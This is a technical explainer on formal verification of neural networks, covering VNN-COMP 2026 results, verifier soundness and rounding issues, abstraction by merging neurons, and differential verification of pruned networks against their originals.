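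Most proofs that cover a whole input range are for small networks. The cersyve problems cover every state of a control system, and their networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs. TLL has proofs over the benchmark's full input range for networks with up to 67 million parameters, but those networks have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero.

The safeNLP benchmark has a different restriction. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that reads those numbers. The region it checks is the smallest box that contains a sample of rewordings. A rewording outside the sample may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

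The share of images verified would probably be higher for randomly chosen images, because the researchers who prepared the CIFAR-100 problems left out images that plain CROWN could verify. But they had also used CROWN in training the networks, which makes networks easier to verify. An ordinary classifier of the same size could be much harder to verify.

### What changed in July 2026

The 2026 edition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points, and PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT. Vibecheck, a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 regular problems, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, and Vibecheck gave no wrong answers.

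Another newcomer, SuperSimple, settled 1,551 problems, or 46%, without the full method. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting anything if neither settles the problem.

The share of problems that α,β-CROWN settled rose from 64.5% to 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.7% to 91.7% on an object-detection benchmark. It barely changed on TinyImageNet and ViT. Small differences between years mean little because, according to the VNN-COMP website, benchmarks should generate their problems from a random seed, so the images may differ. The largest network in both years was VGG-16, which dates from the 2022 edition.

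The Relusplitter benchmark tests whether a verifier's success depends on how the network is written. It takes a problem from an earlier competition and rewrites the network so that it behaves identically but has more neurons that can be either on or off depending on the input, which makes verification harder. α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of these problems in 2025 and all 120 in 2026, although the two years used different sets of problems.

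Researchers can easily find networks that today's tools can't fully verify. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen used six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems about them within 1,000 seconds each. The benchmark deliberately includes many of the hard problems, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of its 60. Training a classifier to be provably robust also lowers its accuracy. One of the six labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% keep their correct label when each pixel value shifts by up to 2/255. For a classifier trained to withstand shifts of up to 8/255, these figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

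### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see whether the property fails. A false proof therefore goes undetected unless another tool finds a counterexample, so the published counts of wrong answers are likely to miss some.

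In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked wrong. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every answer marked wrong is a false proof.

Some benchmarks test for false proofs directly. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas with known answers into networks, as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. SoundnessBench contains problems with counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In 2025 all 50 of its problems had counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN, whose developers created the benchmark, found one for each. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of these problems and CORA for 18, so all 30 proofs were false.

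An unusually good result is therefore worth checking. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the researchers who prepared the benchmark had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 of 200 properties, against 127 for α,β-CROWN. The safer figure for the ViT problems is 123 until another tool confirms ACT's extra proofs.

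### Rounding

Even if a verifier has no bugs, a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding on a real machine, where the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100 million. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

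Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples in the 2025 competition broke the property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers published two sets of scores. One accepted a counterexample only if the property failed exactly on their own machine, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The regular track had 62 wrong answers under the strict scoring and 495 under the tolerant scoring. SobolBox gave 437 of the 495. It only samples inputs, and its developer acknowledges that its "proved" results are unsound.

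The choice of tolerance could also change which tool won a benchmark. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 answers contradicted each other. The strict scoring gave both tools full credit and ranked NNV first. The tolerant scoring marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong and ranked it last. NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain those results.

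The organisers changed the rules again for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* calls this a compromise, since the reference software also rounds.

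The verifiers' own calculations also involve rounding. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. These small errors probably won't invalidate a proof with a wide margin, but they might invalidate one with a margin of a millionth.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a verifier that reports a property as proved usually gives no proof that others can check. One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, as the Lean core does for proofs about LLVM.

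For the network y = a − 2b and the limit 0.6, such a proof would be short. It would record the split on the first neuron and, for each case, a combination of inequalities that rules out a counterexample:

1. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b ≥ 0, so y ≤ 0.
2. If x ≥ 0, then a = x. Adding b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − ½ gives 2b ≥ x − ½, so y = x − 2b ≤ ½.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right, which it can do in exact fractions. The proof is long because it needs an entry for every case in the search. The checker's exact arithmetic also doesn't account for rounding when someone runs the network.

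Several groups, including the developers of Marabou and NeuralSAT, have worked on verifiers that produce such proofs. The competition doesn't require them yet, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

### Verifying a network in parts

Memory also limits how large a network a verifier can handle. The GPUs available in the competition have at most 24 gigabytes, and a verifier has to store its bounds as well as the network. CoVeNN, a 2025 method from NeuralSAT's developers, addresses this by splitting the network into parts and using *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The verifier picks a condition on the values that pass from one part to the next. It proves that the output of the first part always meets this condition, then assumes the condition when checking the next part. CompCert's proof is similarly divided, with one proof for each compiler pass.

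The hard part is choosing the condition. Suppose a verifier splits the network y = a − 2b just after its two neurons, a and b. If it passes only their ranges, a ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0, to the second part, it can prove only that y ≤ 1. If it passes a − b ≤ ½ and b ≥ 0, it can prove that y ≤ ½. Simple conditions are easy to find and store, but they may lose the relationship between neurons that the proof needs.

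### Questions about two networks

Most competition problems concern one network and a condition on its output. LinearizeNN is closer to the surrogate argument, because it asks whether a network stays within a stated margin of a simpler linear model. The network combines an image generator with a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that control the appearance of the scene. For each region of these inputs, the verifier must prove:

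Ax + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

where f is the network and Ax + b is the linear model. This is a proof of the distance ε between a network and its surrogate, not an estimate from samples. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 cases in both years and found a counterexample to the other.

The competition's original file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, couldn't express this comparison directly, so LinearizeNN had to build the linear model into the network by adding a connection that carries the inputs through to the output, much as a miter joins two circuits.

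VNN-LIB 2.0 removes this restriction. Matthew Daggitt announced its release on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025. A single file can now declare several networks, or apply one network to several inputs, and state how their outputs must relate. Users can therefore ask a verifier whether two networks agree within a tolerance on every input in a region.

Two of the 2026 benchmarks use only the new format and involve ACAS Xu networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives results for them but doesn't describe them. Judging by their names, one compares networks that should behave identically, and the other tests whether an output always rises or always falls as an input increases. On the first, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of 50 properties and found counterexamples to the other four, while PyRAT proved 40 and left ten unsettled. On the second,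 all 50 properties were false, and four tools found a counterexample to each.

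## A smaller network that stands in for a larger one

If a network is too large for a verifier, a smaller network can sometimes take its place in the proof. The smaller network is an *abstraction*, built so that any property a verifier proves of it also holds for the original. The original may still satisfy a property that the abstraction violates, so the abstraction's counterexamples can be spurious.

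*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* uses the spurious counterexamples to improve the abstraction. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for model checking, which proves properties of a system by exploring every state it can reach. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella tried abstraction and refinement on neural networks, but only ones with a few dozen neurons. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applied the idea to ReLU networks by merging neurons.

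### Merging two neurons

Take a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ + 2h₂

Raising either neuron raises the output. For two such neurons, Elboher and colleagues substitute a single neuron. From each input it takes the larger of the two incoming weights, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the two outgoing weights:

h = max(0, 3x₁ + 2x₂)

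y′ = 3h

Since the inputs are never negative, h is at least as large as both h₁ and h₂, so y′ is at least as large as y. The highest output is 11 for the original network and 15 for the merged one, both at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

If the property is y ≤ 16, the verifier can prove it using the merged network alone. If the property is y ≤ 12, the verifier returns a counterexample such as x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y′ is 15. The original network outputs 11 on that input, so the counterexample is spurious and the merged neuron has to be split again. Because there are only two neurons, splitting restores the original network, and the verifier proves the property on a second run, so merging only added work in this case.

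The rule fails for negative inputs. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the original network outputs 1 and the merged one outputs 0, so a limit proved for the merged network might not hold for the original. Values from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, but the network's own inputs can be. Adding a constant to each of these inputs can make its range start at 0.

### Sorting the neurons first

Raising one neuron's value in the larger network may push the output up along one path and down along another. Elboher and colleagues therefore split each hidden neuron into copies before merging any neurons. The copies have the same incoming weights, so they carry the same value, but one keeps only the positive outgoing weights and the other only the negative ones. Working backwards from the output, they then split each copy in two again, so that one feeds only neurons that raise the output and the other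 only neurons that lower it. The new network has up to four times as many neurons and gives the same outputs.

Each hidden neuron now belongs to one of four classes, according to the sign of its outgoing weights and its effect on the output. Neurons of the same class and layer can merge. If they raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, and if they lower it, the smaller. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The check then proceeds as follows:

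1. Verify the merged network. If the property holds, it also holds for the original.
2. If the verifier returns a counterexample, run the original network on it. If the property fails there too, the counterexample is real.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, split a neuron off from its merged group and return to step 1.

The program splits off a neuron whose incoming weights and value on the spurious counterexample both differ greatly from the merged neuron's. A split can lower the merged network's output but never below the original's, so every proof is sound. The loop must end, because undoing every merge gives back a network equivalent to the original.

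### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

Elboher and colleagues added this loop to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks with a limit of 20 hours per problem. In one set of problems, they checked two properties on each of the 45 networks. In the other, they checked whether small changes to an input could make the second-best advisory overtake the best. The median times cover only problems that both versions solved.

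| Problems | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on small input changes | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Merging made the typical problem far faster to solve in both sets, but it left 88 more problems unsolved in the second. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs for the second set where the best advisory led by a wide margin, so a rough overestimate was often good enough. The merged networks that settled those problems averaged 104 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals, counting inputs and outputs. In the first set, they averaged 385, more than the originals. Elboher and colleagues think these larger networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

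Merging as far as possible was almost always faster than stopping before the network became too inaccurate, even though it could mean more rounds of splitting. The researchers had expected stopping early to help.

### Why the gains over fast verifiers are modest

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, tested a newer tool of this kind, ARVerifier, with three verifiers on the 186 ACAS Xu problems and 150 problems on networks that classify handwritten digits. Compared with running each verifier alone, adding ARVerifier cut total time by 11.61% for α,β-CROWN, 18.70% for VeriNet and 12.20% for Marabou. It also increased the number of problems solved slightly with each verifier, for example from 316 to 323 with α,β-CROWN.

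ARVerifier was faster on average than α,β-CROWN only because of the problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. The averages suggest that each unsolved problem was counted as taking the full 30 minutes allowed. If so, α,β-CROWN took about 57 minutes in total for the 316 problems it solved, while ARVerifier took about 190 minutes for the 323 it solved. On ACAS Xu, merging raised the average time from 7.88 to 9.52 seconds. Liu, Dong and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN with its default settings, although they say it needs manual tuning to perform best on networks of different sizes.

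The gains are modest partly because the merged networks are hardly smaller than the originals. ARVerifier sorts neurons only by their effect on the output, so its preparation doubles the network instead of quadrupling it. Merging then does little more than undo the doubling. The ACAS Xu networks went from 300 hidden neurons to an average of 267, and the largest digit classifier went from 1,536 to about 1,480. ARVerifier could merge further, but the output would overshoot more, and every spurious counterexample requires another run of the verifier.

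Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, tried to avoid this trade-off by correcting for the overshoot. If the merged network's output y′ always exceeds the original's output y by at least d, then proving y′ ≤ c + d is enough to show that y ≤ c. With this change, their tool finished 2,674 queries instead of 1,618. But they calculate d by subtracting an upper bound on y from a lower bound on y′. When d is positive, y′ ≤ c + d can hold only if the upper bound on y is at most c, which proves the property without any merging. The extra proofs therefore probably come more from bound propagation than from the smaller network.

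The leading verifiers already use CROWN's lines around each ReLU, a kind of abstraction that takes less computation and leaves every neuron in place. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses spurious counterexamples to decide which neuron α,β-CROWN should split. In the paper's example, one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. Splitting the neuron with the narrower range removes more of the error, because at the spurious counterexample its upper line is 2 too high, while the other neuron's is only 1 too high.

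On one image classifier, this choice cut the average number of cases from 1,699 to 8, though the average time fell only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On another classifier, the average time rose from 25 to 31 seconds because of a few very hard problems. So counterexamples can guide a verifier without any merging, but they don't help on every network.

### A stand-in for one question

A merged network can give a different output from the original. In the example, at x₁ = x₂ = ½, the original's output y is 5.5 and the merged network's output y′ is 7.5. A correct proof that y′ is at least 6 there would not show that y is. The merged network can be used to prove only upper limits on y. Proving a lower limit requires another merged network, built for −y.

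Some abstractions also hold only for a particular input range. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) sometimes replace a neuron with a constant instead of merging it. If raising the neuron raises the output, they use the highest value the neuron can take in that range. In the example, h₁ never exceeds 3, so the new output is 3 + 2h₂. Its maximum is 11, which proves at once that y ≤ 12, as merging failed to do. But at x₁ = x₂ = 2, which is outside the range, the new network outputs 19, less than the original's 22.

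Using the input range in this way made Marabou up to 86.3% faster. It also complicates refinement, because the highest value of one neuron may depend on neurons in earlier layers. If the tool undoes its changes in the wrong order, the smaller network may no longer overestimate the original, so Liu, Xing and colleagues record which changes depend on which others.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to find explanations that a verifier can prove. It builds each network for a single input, a chosen set of features and a permitted amount of change, so a different question may need a different network. These merged networks lack the main advantage of a surrogate with a proved ε, which is that the same surrogate can be used to check many properties.

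### Merging neurons that behave alike

Neurons that do nearly the same thing may also be worth merging. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs the network on a set of inputs, records every neuron's values and groups neurons whose values are close. It keeps one neuron from each group and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

Without a further argument, this is unsound. Consider a network with one input:

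a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b

Both neurons output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If we sample only these two inputs, the neurons look identical, and merging them gives a network that always outputs 0. But the original network outputs ½ at x = ½, so a proof that the merged network's output never exceeds 0.1 would not apply to the original.

Ashok and colleagues widen the merged network's bounds at each layer by the distance between each neuron and its replacement, so that a proof about the merged network also applies to the original. But they measure this distance on the sampled inputs, and in the example it is 0. For the proof to be sound, the two neurons must differ by no more than this distance on every input in the region.

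The widening also limits how much can be merged. On a digit classifier with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, Ashok and colleagues could transfer proofs to the original network for 195 images, and the whole process took 36 minutes. With 19.4% removed, DeepPoly still proved the merged network robust for 196 images, but the widened bounds were too loose to transfer any of those proofs.

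Ashok and colleagues suggest that engineers could instead deploy the merged network, in which case nobody would need to prove anything about the original. Merging shrank a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons by 61.7% and reduced its accuracy on test images by only 0.01%. DeepPoly finished checking the merged version in under 21 minutes but timed out after an hour on the original.

When the original network cannot be replaced, Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, cover the inputs that sampling misses. They merge neurons with similar bounds over the whole input region and pass the remaining uncertainty to the next layer. In the example, if x lies between 0.9 and 1, then a lies between 0.9 and 1 and b between 0.8 and 1. Replacing the neurons with these ranges puts y between −0.1 and 0.2, which is wider than the true range of 0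 to 0.1 but contains every possible output. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this kind of merging with an algorithm that outputs either a counterexample or a proof about the original network.

### Smaller networks that are equivalent

It is also possible to merge neurons without changing the output at all. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, adapts *bisimulation*, a notion of equivalence under which two systems match at every step. Neurons in the same layer can share a group if they meet three conditions:

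- They apply the same function, such as max(0, z).
- They add the same constant.
- For each group in the previous layer, their incoming weights from that group have the same sum.

Suppose two neurons in one layer always output the same value v, so they can be merged. In the next layer, one neuron gives them weights 1 and 3, and another gives them weights 2 and 2. Both receive 4v, so they can be merged too. The smaller network then gives the same output as the original on every input, so any property proved of one also holds for the other.

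Prabhakar's algorithm finds the smallest network that this method allows. It starts with all the neurons of a layer in one group and separates those that break a condition. It is fast because it only compares weights and does not search through inputs. However, Prabhakar notes that many networks have few neurons that can be merged this way. Training generally does nothing to make two sums of weights exactly equal.

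Allowing the constants and sums to differ by up to δ permits more merging, and Prabhakar gives an upper bound on the resulting output error. For a network shaped like those of ACAS Xu, with 50 neurons per layer and no weight larger than 1, the bound multiplies earlier errors by 100 at every layer, so an error in the first of the seven layers of weights could grow by a factor of 10¹² before it reached the output. The real error may be far smaller, but Prabhakar left experiments to later work.

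In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) instead compute the error for a particular pair of networks. They join the two networks into a kind of miter that outputs the difference between their results, and bound that difference over the whole input set. This bound is a proved ε, as the surrogate argument requires. They used the method to compress ACAS Xu networks and speed up their verification.

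## A pruned network checked against the original

Engineers often shrink a trained network before using it. *Pruning* removes weights or whole neurons that seem to matter little, and engineers usually train the network some more afterwards to recover lost accuracy. The original network can serve as the specification for the pruned one, so nobody has to write a separate specification. But unlike the merging methods that build a smaller network to overestimate the original, pruning gives no guarantee about the result, so any relation between the two networks has to be proved afterwards.

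### Three meanings of "the same"

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) study three such relations in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. Here, f is the original network, g is the pruned network and X is the set of inputs.

- *ε-equivalence*: on every input in X, each output of g is within ε of the same output of f.
- *Top-1 equivalence*: on every input in X, f and g give their highest score to the same class.
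- *δ-top-1 equivalence*: f and g choose the same class on every input in X where f is at least δ confident.

Confidence here comes from the softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Two networks can be ε-equivalent without being top-1 equivalent. If f scores two classes 1.00 and 0.98, and g scores them 0.98 and 1.00, the scores differ by only 0.02 but the networks choose different classes. Conversely, if g doubles all of f's scores, the two networks always choose the same class, but their scores may be far apart.

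δ-top-1 equivalence is really a refinement. Where f is confident, g must copy its choice, and elsewhere g may choose anything.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out that approximate equivalence may hold in each round of pruning but not between the first and last networks. If ten rounds each move the outputs by up to 0.05, the last network may be 0.5 away from the original. Top-1 equivalence does carry over from round to round, but δ-top-1 equivalence doesn't, because g may be less confident than f on an input, and the next network's top class may then differ from g's.

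### How hard the problem is in general

Deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent or top-1 equivalent is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Both proofs start from single-network verification, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a network meet a list of linear conditions.

For ε-equivalence, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) compares the network n with a second network that contains n and an encoding of the conditions. The encoding ensures that the two networks' outputs differ by at least ε only if some input meets all the conditions. A method that could always check equivalence quickly could therefore also verify single networks quickly.

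The 2024 proof for top-1 equivalence uses two networks with two classes each. Write every condition as "this quantity is below 0", and let m(x) be the largest of these quantities on input x. ReLUs can compute m(x), because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The two networks then give these scores:

f: n₁(x) + 1 and n₁(x) − 1

g: m(x) and −m(x)

Here n₁(x) is the first output of n. Network f always chooses the first class, and network g chooses the second class exactly when m(x) is negative, which means x meets every condition. So an input on which f and g disagree is a solution to the original problem.

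The other half of each proof again needs a hint. Sälzer and Lange's list of which ReLUs are on works if it covers both networks, and it repairs a gap in the 2021 proof. For δ-top-1 equivalence, the argument about the hint doesn't apply because softmax isn't piecewise linear, so Teuber and colleagues show only that the problem is at least as hard.

These results cover arbitrary pairs of networks, whereas a pruned network is usually close to its original. That similarity may do little to help a general-purpose solver. Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave the solver Z3 two identical copies of a digit classifier with 7,960 parameters, and it proved them equivalent in about 2.5 seconds. When they changed one weight, Z3 needed 30 seconds to prove that the outputs stayed within a loose tolerance. When they changed two weights, it found no answer in 10 minutes.

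### Tracking the difference

Each neuron left in a pruned network corresponds to one in the original network, which serves as the specification. SAT sweeping relies on such matches, which most trained networks don't have with their specifications. The values of matched neurons are close but not equal, so a verifier can't merge them, but it can compute bounds on how much they differ. This is called *differential verification*. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced it in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff and improved it the same year with NeuroDiff.

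Suppose pruning and retraining changed one weight from 1 to 0.9, and x lies between −1 and 1:

original: a = max(0, x)

pruned: b = max(0, 0.9x)

If we bound a and b separately, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.9, so a − b could be anywhere between −0.9 and 1. But before the ReLUs the difference is x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so a − b also lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The true range is 0 to 0.1.

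The next layer may have changed weights too. If it multiplies a by 2 in the original and b by 1.9 in the pruned network, then:

2a − 1.9b = 2(a − b) + (2 − 1.9)b

The first term is the difference carried over from the previous layer, and the second is the difference the new weight adds. Together they bound the result between −0.2 and 0.29, while separate intervals bound it only between −1.71 and 2. If a layer's weights are unchanged, the second term is zero.

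ReluDiff works best when the two networks have similar weights. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues ran it on ACAS Xu networks whose weights had been reduced to a lower precision, which changed them by about 0.00009 on average. It proved equivalence quickly. On retrained networks, where the average change was about 0.48, it could not prove ε-equivalence for ε of 0.05 or less.

Their own tool, NNEquiv, divides the inputs into pieces on which the first network is linear or nearly so and sends each piece through the second network, without comparing weights. It proved the retrained networks equivalent within 0.05 in about 3 and 5 minutes, on input regions chosen to be difficult for an earlier version of the tool. It can also compare networks with different structures, such as a small network trained to imitate a larger one, which ReluDiff can't do because it requires the layers to correspond.

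### A zonotope for the difference

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2024, tracks differences with zonotopes instead of simple ranges. A *zonotope* describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here x is already such an unknown. Because a ReLU bends, each one that may be on or off adds an unknown of its own to cover the error:

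a = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁

b = 0.45x + 0.225 + 0.225e₂

Subtracting these gives a − b between −0.5 and 0.55. This range is tighter than separate intervals would give, because most of the x terms cancel. The two error terms don't cancel, because the verifier doesn't track that the ReLUs bend in nearly the same way.

VeryDiff therefore keeps a third zonotope for the difference itself. It starts at 0, since both networks receive the same input, and passes through the layers alongside the other two. In the example it becomes:

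a − b = 0.05x + 0.05e₃

This again lies between −0.1 and 0.1, but it also records how the difference depends on x, which later layers can use. Each pair of ReLUs has nine possible cases, because each neuron may be always on, always off or undecided. Given the preceding zonotopes, VeryDiff's update is exact in six of these cases and approximate in the other three.

If the final bounds are too loose, VeryDiff halves the input region along the dimension that seems to matter most and checks each half. It is sound in exact arithmetic, but it has no guarantee of completeness because it never splits individual neurons.

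### Why confidence helps

Difference bounds don't help much with plain top-1 equivalence. Suppose VeryDiff has proved that pruning changes class A's lead over class B by at most 0.5. If A leads by 3 on some input in the original network, it still leads by at least 2.5 after pruning. But top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where A leads by only 0.1, and under the same bound B could lead by as much as 0.4 after pruning.

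Experimental results are consistent with this argument. Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without difference tracking on two sets of top-1 problems about digit classifiers. Tracking lowered the number of proofs slightly, from 895 to 885 in one set and from 1,433 to 1,401 in the other, because it took time and gave little useful information.

δ-top-1 equivalence avoids the near-ties. If f has confidence of at least δ in class i, then the softmax formula gives, for every other class j:

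(1 − δ) exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ exp(zⱼ)

and therefore zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ))

At δ = 0.9, the winning class must lead by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. A pruned network makes the same choice if no lead shrinks by that much. Proving that every score stays within 1.09 of its original value would be enough, since by the earlier rule a choice is safe when its lead exceeds 2ε.

The gap condition is exact for two classes. With more classes, it also admits some inputs on which f's confidence is below δ. For example, with five classes and δ = 0.9, f's top class can lead every other class by 2.2 with a confidence of only 69%. The proof remains sound because it covers more inputs than it needs to, but VeryDiff may find counterexamples among the extra inputs, where the specification doesn't apply.

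### VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, which they ran on the two networks joined into one, as in a miter. The table shows how many properties each tool proved, and how many VeryDiff proved without difference tracking.

| Networks | Hidden neurons in the original | Inputs | Property | Problems | VeryDiff | VeryDiff without tracking | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
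| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | ε-equivalence, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| MNIST digits | 200 | 784 | ε-equivalence, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| Particle jets | 40–160 | 16 | δ-top-1 equivalence | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |

The ACAS Xu problems use the input regions from Katz's properties, with 5–30% of the neurons removed. The MNIST problems use regions around 100 images, with 5% of the neurons removed. In some of these problems, every pixel may shift by 3 to 6 grey levels out of 255, and in others 15 to 24 chosen pixels may take any value. The particle-jet classifiers are small networks of a kind that could filter collision data in real time at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Their input regions are much wider, extending up to three standard deviations from the average in every input.

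The MNIST results are the best evidence for difference tracking. VeryDiff proved 15 times as many properties with it as without it, and twice as many as α,β-CROWN. On the other two sets, VeryDiff beat α,β-CROWN by almost as much without tracking as with it, so most of that advantage must come from something else. One likely reason is that VeryDiff splits input regions with little computation, which works well when a network has few inputs. Another is that the researchers ran every tool on a single processor thread, while α,β-CROWN usually gets much of its speed from GPUs.

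Tracking still saved time on the particle-jet problems. For one classifier with 10% of its neurons removed, VeryDiff proved 0.9-top-1 equivalence in 5 minutes. Without tracking, it had covered only 19% of the input region after 10 minutes.

VeryDiff is weaker at finding counterexamples. It found 62 on the MNIST problems, while α,β-CROWN, which begins with a strong attack, found 110. Someone who suspects that two networks differ should probably run an attack first.

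Larger networks are harder to check. A further set of 3,200 MNIST problems included some networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons. VeryDiff proved 484 of these problems, found counterexamples for 310, and left about three-quarters unsettled. Engineers had removed 21% or 51% of the weights from these networks and then retrained them.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

VeryDiff found a counterexample for 1,427 of the 1,600 problems on the particle-jet classifiers. Some of the pruned networks had accuracy as low as 33%, compared with about 75% for the originals, so they could hardly have been equivalent.

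But most of the counterexamples came from networks that pruning had barely damaged. Of the 40 pruned networks, 23 kept their test accuracy to within about 1.1 percentage points of the originals'. Each network had 40 problems, so the 17 damaged ones account for at most 680 counterexamples, which leaves at least 747 from the other 23.

Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that two networks behave alike over a wide region. The disagreements may still be rare in practice, since a region that lets all 16 inputs vary independently contains many combinations that real collisions would never produce. The proofs and counterexamples don't measure how often the networks would disagree on real collisions.

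For three of the networks, both tools proved equivalence only at δ = 0.9999999, which limits the proofs to inputs where the original's leading class is ahead by more than 16. If the original is rarely that confident, the proofs cover few inputs.

### Quantised networks

Instead of removing weights, engineers can store them less precisely, which is called *quantisation*. For example, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.875 when rounded to the nearest sixteenth. Quantisation should suit differential verification because it keeps the network's structure and barely changes the weights. But many quantised networks also round the values that pass between layers, so their output changes in small steps and is no longer piecewise linear.

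A more basic problem is that tools such as VeryDiff treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Teuber and colleagues note that no available tool for comparing networks had a proper argument for soundness under rounding. Widening each bound slightly covers the verifier's own rounding errors but not those of the network when it runs. Teuber and colleagues therefore left out the networks with 16-bit weights on which Paulsen, Wang and Wang had tested their tools, since the question there is how much rounding changes the output.

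Zhang, Song and Sun built QEBVerif (2023) to prove a limit on the error that quantisation introduces into a network. Teuber and colleagues describe it as sound and complete for quantised networks, but it doesn't apply directly to pruned or retrained ones.

### When the original is wrong

A pruned network proved equivalent to the original has the original's faults as well as its strengths. Katz and colleagues found an input on which one ACAS Xu network breaks property 8. If engineers pruned that network and proved the result top-1 equivalent over the same region, the pruned network would break property 8 on the same input. Similarly, a perfect copy of a particle-jet classifier that is wrong about a quarter of the time would make the same errors.

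Taking confidence into account doesn't remove this problem. Teuber and colleagues state that they treat the original network and its confidence as trustworthy. If the original gives a wrong answer with high confidence, a δ-top-1 equivalent network must be wrong too. Where the original's confidence is low, the pruned network may do better or worse.

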